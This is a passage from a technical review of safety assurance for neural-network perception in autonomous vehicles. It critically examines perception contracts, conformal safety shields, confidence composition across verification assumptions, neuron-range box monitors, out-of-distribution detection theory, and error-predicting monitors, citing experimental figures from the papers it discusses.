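A contract gives the permitted readings for a known state, but a moving car must infer the state from a reading. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract's preimage $M^{-1}(y)$, the set of all true states in which reading $y$ is permitted. For example, if readings never exceed the true distance by more than 2 m, a reading of 30 m means the obstacle is at least 28 m away. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned preimages for control.

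Miao and colleagues proved that the corrected system is safe if the network conforms. They then learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, using a neural network that produces a range of answers instead of one. The correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 cruise-control scenarios that had failed without it. The corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

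In the other 12 scenarios, the true state sometimes lay outside the learned set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. One of the three steering controllers accounted for nine of the 12 failures, and another had none. How much a perception error matters may therefore depend heavily on the controller, which supports deriving the requirement from the controller.

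Missed obstacles are harder to handle. Suppose a network sometimes reports an empty road when a vehicle is 10 m ahead. Any contract the network satisfies must allow for that error, so a car that acts on the riskiest state the contract allows would brake whenever the network reported an empty road. The designers can avoid this only by leaving the miss out of the contract, which means assuming it will not happen.

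*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) leaves out such cases by setting an explicit probability. Its perception component returns a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. A "shield" permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. In an aircraft-taxiing study, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with one that assumed perfect perception.

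At ten images per second, a set of possible states that contains the true state 99.9% of the time would miss it about once every 100 seconds. The intended guarantee also covers only the current action and assumes perfect perception afterwards. If no action is safe in every state in the set, the shield permits none, and a person or another system has to take over.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

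A vehicle's safety proof usually depends on more than perception. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles using sonar. They identify six assumptions behind its proof:

| Assumption | When it matters |
|---|---|
| The true state is one for which verification succeeded | always |
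| The vehicle moves as the model predicts | always |
| The error in the distance to an obstacle is bounded | when the vehicle detects an obstacle |
| The errors in the range and heading to the pipeline are bounded | always |
| The detector misses no obstacles | when it detects none |
| The detector reports no phantom obstacles | when it detects one |

The right-hand column follows their explanation rather than their printed formula, which swaps the last two rows. Separating the cases avoids needless alarms, because a poor distance estimate does not matter if there is no obstacle to avoid.

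The third assumption has the form $|D_T - D_O| \le \varepsilon$, where $D_T$ is the true distance, $D_O$ is the observed distance and $\varepsilon$ is the error bound. Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot observe $D_T$ directly, so it can only estimate the probability that the assumption holds. They propose a separate monitor for each assumption and a rule for combining the probabilities.

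*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea. The simplest way to combine the monitors' confidences is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The product is correct if the assumptions are independent and each monitor is calibrated, meaning that its assumption holds 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8.

The test used 194 runs of a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 m and 50 m from the pipeline. Two monitors each checked one assumption. The first checked whether the vehicle's true state was in the verified region, the set of states for which verification had succeeded. It kept many weighted guesses about the vehicle's position and heading, and its confidence was the share of the total weight on guesses inside that region. The second checked whether recent measurements fitted the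 models of motion and sensing. Some runs started outside the verified region, and in a third of cases a fin could jam and limit the vehicle's turning.

Ruchkin and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it gave a safe moment higher confidence than an unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. The product of the two monitors' confidences scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors. A method that learned from joint records of both monitors scored 0.92. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so a correct warning that they had failed was rarely a false alarm about safety.

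The confidence figures were less reliable. In its worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on average. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for this vehicle but barely reduced it in a second case study of a car climbing a hill. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, the proved bound allows the product to overstate the probability that both assumptions hold by up to 25 percentage points.

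None of the deliberate faults was a misread sonar image, so the test provides little evidence about perception errors. The first monitor infers the vehicle's position from sensor measurements, using a model of their errors. If the real errors consistently fall outside that model, the monitor may assign high probability to the wrong position. Multiplication is also risky when one cause breaks several assumptions. Murky water, for example, could make the detector both miss obstacles and misjudge their distance. For this reason, the earlier position paper recommends monitoring assumptions about the same component together.

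### Testing the derived requirement

Published work often lacks even a clear statement of the requirement. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and run-time assurance of physical systems. They found that assumptions about sensing and perception were frequently underspecified and that authors rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

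Once engineers have stated the requirement, they can test it wherever they can record the true distance. For the braking car, an approach to an obstacle passes if the network reports 20.75 m or less by the time the car is 18.75 m away, and fails otherwise. About 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This result applies only to roads that the test approaches represent, so the engineers still have to decide what counts as representative.

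The derived requirement also gives a run-time monitor less to do. The monitor only has to determine whether an obstacle is within 18.75 m, with 2 m to spare, rather than identify objects or measure distances at 80 m. That may still be too much for a simple device, as Jackson and colleagues' example of a lidar monitor in snowfall suggests.

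## Monitors that ask whether an input is familiar

A monitor that cannot measure the distance to an obstacle can still compare the current image with the training images. If the image is too different, the monitor rejects it. Otherwise the controller uses the network's distance estimate. This method requires no ground truth while the car is driving, but it does require a definition of "familiar" that a computer can check, and it assumes that the network is accurate enough on familiar images.

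### The box monitor

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact definition of a familiar input. It studies an Audi network that takes a camera image and suggests the next point for the car to drive to. One property to be proved was that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, and the network is too large for verification tools to analyze whole. A tool that starts from every possible combination of pixel values also finds counterexamples that experts reject, such as images with no texture.

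They therefore started near the end of the network. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer is a list of numbers (neuron values) calculated from the list before it. Let $v_i(x)$ be the value of neuron $i$ in some late layer when the network processes image $x$. The method has four steps:

1. Run every image in the data set $D$ through the network and record each neuron's smallest and largest value.
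2. Widen each range by a small margin $\delta$, a refinement that appears in the later tutorial by Cheng and colleagues:

$$m_i = \min_{x \in D} v_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in D} v_i(x) + \delta$$

3. Let $F$ be the remaining layers and $U$ the set of unsafe outputs. Prove that no list of values $v$ satisfies both

$$m_i \le v_i \le M_i \ \text{ for every } i \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(v) \in U$$

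4. On the road, reject any image that puts at least one neuron outside its range.

Together the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The remaining layers receive only these neurons' values, so if no point in the box leads to an unsafe output, no accepted image can either.

Steering left is unsafe only if the road bends right, so the proof also needs a way to represent the bend. Cheng and colleagues train a small second network to detect the bend from the same late neuron values. The verification tool then considers only the points in the box that this network classifies as a bend.

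The same method would work like this for the braking car, with a layer of just two neurons. The network's reading is $50v_1$ metres, and the recognizer reports a near obstacle, meaning one within 18.75 m, whenever $v_2 \le 0.25$. By the requirement derived from the controller's proof, the reading must then be at most 20.75 m. The data set has four images:

| True distance | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Reading | Recognizer |
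|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 m | near |
| 16 m | 0.3 | 0.2 | 15 m | near |
| 42 m | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 m | not near |
| 60 m | 1.2 | 1.1 | 60 m | not near |

With $\delta = 0.05$, the box runs from 0.15 to 1.25 for $v_1$ and from 0.05 to 1.15 for $v_2$. The proof fails because the box contains the point (1.2, 0.1), where the recognizer reports a near obstacle but the reading is 60 m. Each value is familiar on its own, but no image in the data produced the two together.

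Cheng and colleagues found that plain boxes were often too coarse in this way, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the example, $v_1 - v_2$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, or between −0.15 and 0.15 after widening. If $v_2$ is at most 0.25, $v_1$ is at most 0.4 and the reading is at most 20 m, so the proof succeeds. The monitor must also check the difference, so it would reject (1.2, 0.1).

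They used data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the Audi network cannot suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend if the monitor accepts the image. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead there, and suspected that the network itself was the reason.

Other researchers have varied the shape of the familiar region. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each neuron is on or off and stores every pattern that occurs in the data. Later versions of the box monitor group similar images and give each group its own box. Schotschneider and colleagues report that one such version, published in 2024, performed well on object detectors with little extra computation.

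### What the proof leaves open

The proof covers only the later layers, so every step of it can be correct even when the car fails to brake for an obstacle. Suppose an unlit trailer stands 15 m ahead at dusk, and the earlier layers turn the image into the values (1.1, 1.0). Both values and their difference are within range, so the monitor accepts the image. The recognizer reports no near obstacle, the reading is 55 m, and the car does not brake.

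The recognizer is also learned. Cheng and colleagues assume that if it is right on all the training data, it is right on every possible input, which they call perfect generalization. Without this assumption, their guarantee becomes statistical and holds with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the share of all inputs that have the property but that the recognizer misses. A small $\gamma$ can mislead when the property is rare. If 1% of images contain a near obstacle and the recognizer misses a tenth of those, $\gamma$ is only 0.1%, but the proof leaves out one in ten of the dangerous images.

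For the braking car, the assumption that the recognizer reports every obstacle within 18.75 m replaces the requirement on the reading. On accepted images, this assumption implies the original requirement and may be stronger. Engineers gain only if a yes-or-no answer is easier to get right, or to test, than a distance. They could avoid the recognizer by proving a property of the output alone, such as a maximum steering angle, but a simple limit on the output would enforce that without a proof about the network.

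Late layers also lack some of the information in the image. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a recognizer for traffic in adjacent lanes from these layers, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network tends to discard whatever its output does not depend on. An oddity that earlier layers discard cannot push any later value out of range, so a monitor watching the later layers will miss it.

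A further assumption is that the data covered the domain. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded ranges may be narrower than the ranges all possible inputs would produce. Verification tools can compute ranges that hold for every input, which would make the monitor unnecessary, but those ranges can be too wide for the proof to succeed.

Gaps in the data can cause false alarms, and engineers can estimate how many to expect if new images are exchangeable with the recorded ones. With 9,999 recorded images, the chance that the next one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron is at most 2 in 10,000. For 100 neurons, the chance of at least one new record is at most 2%, which at ten images per second means at most one false alarm every five seconds on average. A wider margin lowers this rate. Engineers cannot use the same data to estimate how many errors the monitor will miss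 in scenes that the data does not contain.

### Written rules for operating conditions

A monitor can instead check the stated operating conditions directly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) calls this ODD monitoring and distinguishes it from detecting inputs unlike the training data. The conditions may concern position, speed, weather or lighting. For the braking car, the rules might require at least 1,000 lux of daylight, a dry reading from the rain sensor and a speed of at most 54 km/h.

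A program that compares three measurements with three limits is small enough to verify completely. Relying on it still requires assuming that the network interprets every scene within those limits accurately enough. Low sun reflecting off a wet road just after rain has stopped would fall within all three limits but might still blind the camera.

The link between the rules and the images is informal. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes a distribution of pixels from an ODD, which people describe in terms of weather, roads and traffic. An ageing camera, for instance, changes the pixels while the weather and the road stay the same. Dario and colleagues likewise find that the limits of a system's operating conditions do not always match the limits that matter for its data.

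The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues puts the difficulty in logical terms. If $\varphi'$ is the complete ODD that people have in mind and $\varphi$ is the version they manage to write down, then $\varphi'$ implies $\varphi$, but not the reverse. A monitor that checks $\varphi$ accepts every input it should, plus an unknown number that it should reject. In the extreme case, $\varphi$ is "true" and the monitor accepts everything. The written version may also refer to events the system cannot observe.

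Aviation researchers have tried to make the link more precise. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines the ODD through explicit data parameters instead of scenarios. Dario and colleagues describe work by Cappi and colleagues on camera-based landing, which uses projection geometry to turn limits on the aircraft's position into limits on where the runway should appear in the image. That part of the link is exact, but geometry cannot determine what worn paint or wet tarmac will look like.

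*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data instead of having experts write it, partly to capture dependencies between parameters that experts may leave implicit. The ODD's boundary then depends on which conditions the engineers recorded, so this monitor also tests for familiarity. But it uses named parameters such as speed or brightness, which people can inspect more easily than neuron values.

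### No agreed meaning of "out of distribution"

Most researchers call familiarity monitors out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. An OOD input is usually defined as one not drawn from the distribution of the training data, but this definition doesn't specify that distribution. Engineers have only a finite set of images, which many different distributions could have produced.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD) should depend on the application. For most tasks, it recommends counting an input as OOD if its correct label does not occur in the training data. It also notes that some researchers include changes in appearance, and offers another definition, under which an input is OOD if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) instead counts samples as OOD if their probability density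 under the reference distribution is arbitrarily small.

These definitions can classify the same photograph differently. If a network trained only in clear weather is given a photograph of an ordinary car in dense fog, the photograph is in-distribution by its label but OOD by its appearance. Under the definition based on the model's ability to generalize, the answer depends on how well the network copes with fog. The label definition is also a poor fit for a network that estimates distance, because it has no list of categories for a new object to fall outside.

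A similar problem arises when images change by degrees. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) finds no objective level of perturbation at which an image becomes OOD, so building a test set for detectors requires subjective choices. One group kept only the images that two people had independently labelled as OOD, which excludes the unclear cases that a monitor still has to classify on the road.

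### When detection can be learned

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider any test for unfamiliar inputs that gives each input a score and rejects inputs with certain scores. They prove that if different inputs can share a score, there are always unfamiliar distributions on which the test does no better than chance.

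To illustrate the proof, suppose the familiar data consists of rolls of a fair die, and the score is the probability of each roll under that die. Every roll scores 1/6, even if it comes from a loaded die that always lands on six, so no rule based on this score can tell the two dice apart.

For a car, the equivalent would be a journey on which every image is of a rare but familiar kind. Suppose a network makes errors on one in 1,000 images that resemble its training data, and all of those images show a low winter sun. On a December afternoon, most images might be of this kind. Because each one resembles the training data, a monitor that checks images one at a time would probably accept them all.

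Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers must specify which unfamiliar distributions they want to detect. They also prove that no test is perfect when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In one of the best-known failures, generative models trained on photographs of clothing assign higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the models' estimates rather than to overlap.

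In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone. They start with a family of pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm, given enough data, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair. If the family contains all possible pairs, no algorithm can do this for any non-trivial set of detectors.

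Excluding overlap is not enough either. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible one-megapixel colour images has more than seven million digits. Because learnability is a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited data, it is little help with so many possible inputs.

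Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under certain other conditions. When there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and inputs lie within a bounded range, as pixel values do, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector can come close to the best achievable result on the familiar inputs and on every possible unfamiliar distribution. They also prove learnability in a case where there is a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones may be impossible to detect reliably, and they leave the theory of that case open. Their longer study, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis to a measure that does not depend on a threshold and again advises against expecting a detector that works everywhere.

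Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no fixed limit on the amount of data. But they prove that detection is learnable if a gap larger than some known distance $\tau$ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, or if the two distributions don't overlap and one has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region, engineers can calculate in advance how much data is enough.

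The procedure accepts an input only if no pair of distributions consistent with the data would make it unfamiliar. With a gap of $\tau$, it accepts an image exactly when the image lies within $\tau$ of some training image. This rule is simple and, if the gap exists, never accepts an unfamiliar input.

It is doubtful that the gap exists in driving. A distant pedestrian in dark clothing changes only a small patch of an image of an empty road, whereas two harmless photographs of empty roads may differ in almost every pixel. A pixel-based distance would therefore put the dangerous image closer to the training data than many safe ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate dangerous images from safe ones in its internal layers. The monitor would then again depend on an assumption about what the earlier layers do with the image.

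### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Some detectors based on a trained classifier test whether an input's neuron values are far from those in the training data, and others test whether the classifier is uncertain about the label. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither test checks whether the input comes from a different distribution, and an unfamiliar input can pass both.

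In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its neuron values for the two largely overlapped. A standard distance-based detector scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the familiar classes, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The box monitor also uses neuron values, so a similar overlap would prevent it from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

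To measure how much information the neuron values contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error stayed above 5% on a difficult image set. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong because their oracle was a linear classifier and a more complex one might do better. Actual detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because the most useful neuron values differed between unfamiliar data sets.

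Detectors based on uncertainty can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, because many ordinary photographs contain several objects, which makes a classifier uncertain about the label. Across 14 networks, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

Common remedies helped only partly. Training a network to be uncertain about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Adding an "anything else" category worked only when its examples resembled the later unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues consider such resemblance unrealistic for driving, where unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

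These experiments used classifiers, mostly of images, and usually counted a new kind of object as something to detect. They show that such detectors are unreliable at recognizing unfamiliar inputs, which is a different task from recognizing inputs that the network misclassifies.

### Familiarity as a precaution

Supporters of these monitors can accept much of this criticism, because not all of them claim that the monitors detect errors. Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers should monitor neuron ranges whether or not they attempt a proof, since an unusually high or low value may indicate that the data is incomplete or that the car has left its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives detection a similar role. A safety claim assumes certain operating limits, and the detector is meant to show when the system has crossed them.

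On this view, an alarm means that evidence is missing. Engineers have no measured failure rate for an image unlike any in their tests, so slowing down is reasonable even if the network has read the image correctly.

According to *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, any pattern its monitor reports as unseen is absent from the data, which should make the monitor easier to certify than one that relies on statistics. The claim about unseen patterns is exact and easy to test, but it covers only the inputs the monitor rejects, and the car's safety depends on the inputs it accepts.

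The assumption is that the failure rate measured in tests still applies to the images the monitor accepts. This is easier to test than a claim about all possible images, because engineers can measure the rate on recorded images that the monitor accepts. But the December journey shows how the assumption can fail even if every image is familiar.

Even a detector used as a precaution needs evidence that it works. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that developers evaluate detectors on test sets, and argues that the results are too weak to establish the very low error rates that safety requires.

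Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, agree that good benchmark scores cannot support a safety claim, and note that many detectors are themselves built with machine learning. They call for a rigorous method of designing, verifying and validating detectors, tied to the system's function and operating domain. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues also calls for such a method and presents its own demonstration as an example of poor practice. The demonstration tested a network for handwritten digits, using pictures of clothing as the only unfamiliar inputs. For about 4,000 of the 10,000 pictures, the network assigned a probability of at least 95% to one digit.

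The tutorial also warns against assuming that neuron values follow a bell curve. A common rule rejects any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would keep 99.7% of familiar values under that assumption. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees only that about 89% of values fall within that distance. To guarantee 99.7%, the monitor would have to accept values up to about 18 standard deviations from the mean, and it would then detect far fewer unfamiliar inputs.

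## Monitors trained to predict perception errors

With a familiarity monitor, engineers must assume that the network reads familiar images correctly. Other monitors are trained to predict the network's errors directly. To build one, engineers run the network on recordings for which they know the true state and note where its output was wrong. They then fit a monitor to separate wrong outputs from good ones. They need the true state to build and test the monitor, but not to use it while the car is driving.

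### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues made the case for this change of target in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the right answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is correct:

$$D_f = \{\, x : f(x) = \Omega(x) \,\}$$

A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others. The definition is exact and specific to one network, so retraining changes the scope even if the training data stays the same.

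Requiring the output to equal the true label suits a network that assigns labels. For the braking car's distance estimates, the requirement derived from the controller's proof replaces equality, so an image is outside the scope only if the obstacle is within 18.75 m and the estimate is above 20.75 m.

But nobody can write down the whole set. Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical" because it requires the true answer and the network's output for every possible input. Engineers can only check recorded images one at a time to see whether each belongs to the set.

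Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to test how well unfamiliarity predicts error. They paired each of three standard collections of small images with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new categories, three with images altered by brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. They ran two networks on each of the 27 pairings. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject exactly those and count the remaining errors.

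Such a detector should do best on new categories, because a network is always wrong about a category it lacks. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the 18 cases. It did worse on the altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The 7% depends heavily on the share of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every unfamiliar one. If half of all images are unfamiliar, a perfect OOD detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, it misses about 86%. Ordinary driving is probably closer to the second case.

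Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that OOD scores were a poor guide to which one caught the most errors. A box monitor caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at detecting unfamiliar images. They improved this monitor slightly by fitting the box only to training images that the network classified correctly. One network got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the box. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

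### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues used the same method in an experiment that combined three kinds of monitor. The task was to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The written ODD included a "landing cone", a range of positions and angles that begins 3 nautical miles from the runway. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public data set made for this task, only 7,868, or about 64%, lay inside the cone. Defining the domain by the training data would therefore have given a different domain from the written one.

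They discarded the other images, trained a small object detector on most of the rest, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. To count as correct, the overlap between the reported and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area that the two boxes covered together. Each image then had to pass three monitors:

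- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the landing cone.
- The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected values that were extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The model-scope monitor was a box monitor on the network's last layer, fitted only to correct detections.

Let $y_i$ be the right answer for image $x_i$, and let $m(x_i) = 1$ mean that the monitor rejects it. Dario and colleagues score a monitor on $n$ images with three quantities:

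$$\text{safety gain} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1 \,\}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 0 \,\}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1 \,\}$$

Here $\#$ is the number of images that meet the conditions. The first quantity is the share of images that are rejected errors, the second is the share that are missed errors, and the third is the share that are false alarms. The last column below can be calculated from the other three.

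| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| all three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors together reduced undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but 31.1% of all images were good ones that the monitors wrongly rejected. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains.

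The results in the last column are less encouraging. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images and achieved a safety gain of 9.7%. Rejecting the same number at random would have achieved 8.2%. Among the images the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time. Most of the fall in undetected errors therefore came from using the network less often. The model-scope monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, with nearly twice the safety gain of random rejection.

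This is a harsh way to judge the ODD monitor, which is a precaution and not an error detector. The strict overlap rule also counts some slightly misplaced boxes as errors, though a controller might tolerate them.

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the change. The OOD monitor had a residual hazard of zero in six of the 15 conditions, but it rejected every image in five of those and 99.8% in the sixth. Under medium frosted blur it rejected only 19% of images and caught fewer errors than random rejection would have.

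Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the model-scope monitor caught about 6% of these errors while rejecting 46% of the good outputs. This is probably because the monitor examines the values behind each reported runway, so it has nothing to examine when the network reports none. The same weakness would be serious for the braking car, because the car's worst error is overlooking an obstacle.

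Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems. They used deliberately simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so the figures don't show the best each category can do.

### Learning from examples of failure

The box monitor learned only from correct detections. A supervised monitor also learns from errors, which should help it recognize images where the network has missed something.

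In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built such a monitor for an object detector used to find people. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It learns to make the two agree when the detector finds everyone and disagree when the detector misses someone. On the road, a large disagreement leads to a rejection.

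On 2,693 test images, the monitor scored 0.929 at separating safe images from unsafe ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Three OOD detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543, so they were almost useless for this purpose on ordinary photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the detectors had never received examples of errors, but a simpler supervised monitor that used only DINO's description was also clearly worse than the full method.

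Zimmermann and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5% on a separate set of images. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. With the same threshold on photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unusual images, which contradicts its results for unusual images.

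Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tried a similar approach on a driving task. Their monitor summarizes the internal values of a lidar-based object detector over four successive frames and predicts whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor ahead of the car. They trained it on 22,507 labelled frames and tested it on 6,019 others, 918 of which contained a miss.

The best version scored 0.704. Its false-alarm rate rose steeply with the share of errors it had to catch:

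| Share of error frames caught | Share of good frames rejected |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |
| 99% | over 90% |

At the 95% setting, the monitor would accept only about a fifth of the frames, and 3.6% of those would contain errors, compared with 15.3% of all frames. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at predicting errors, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more objects detected with high confidence. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as one signal among several, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

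A version trained to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead scored 0.687, almost as high as the 0.692 of the matching version for the current frame. At 15 m/s, a car travels 22.5 m in that time, which is more than the braking car needs to stop. However, misses often last several frames, so the monitor may partly be recognizing a miss that has already begun.

The scores of 0.929 and 0.704 come from different sensors, detectors and definitions of a miss, so they don't show which method is better. A monitor's results can also differ between evaluations. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which several methods that had done well in their original papers gave unsatisfactory results.

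### Turning a score into a guarantee

A trained monitor produces a score, and somebody has to decide which scores are good enough. Conformal prediction, the technique behind the statistical contracts, can set the threshold, and its guarantee holds however poor the underlying network is. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues use it this way in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*. Their network predicts from images the margin by which a vehicle meets a requirement, and calibration turns the prediction into a lower bound. A negative margin means a violation. In its simplest form, the calibration has three steps:

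1. Take $n$ recorded journeys with known true states, and pick one random moment from each. Record how far the predicted margin exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't.
2. Sort these overestimates. For a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, let $C$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.
3. On the road, subtract $C$ from each predicted margin $\hat\rho$. Certify the moment as safe only if the result is at least zero.

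The guarantee for the true margin $\rho$ at a random moment of a new journey is then

$$P(\hat\rho - C \le \rho) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

In one test, Hoxha and colleagues used 1,066 calibration recordings of real traffic and a permitted failure rate of 10%, so $C$ was the 961st smallest overestimate. A less accurate network would have produced a larger $C$, so the monitor would have certified fewer moments.

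The guarantee requires the new journey to be exchangeable with the calibration journeys. Hoxha and colleagues drew both at random from the same collection, so this assumption is reasonable for their test, but it may not hold on another road or in another season. The images were small overhead views generated from the recorded positions of vehicles, which are much easier to interpret than camera images.

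The lower bounds held at least 90% of the time for every requirement in the test, but for one requirement the monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe. Both results are possible because the vehicle violated this requirement only about 4% of the time. The guarantee allows the bound to fail at 10% of all moments, so the bound could fail at every unsafe moment without breaking the guarantee.

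Hoxha and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration, which uses the largest overestimate from each journey. It produced no false certificates in the test, but it reduced the share of moments certified as safe from 85% to 52% for the same requirement.

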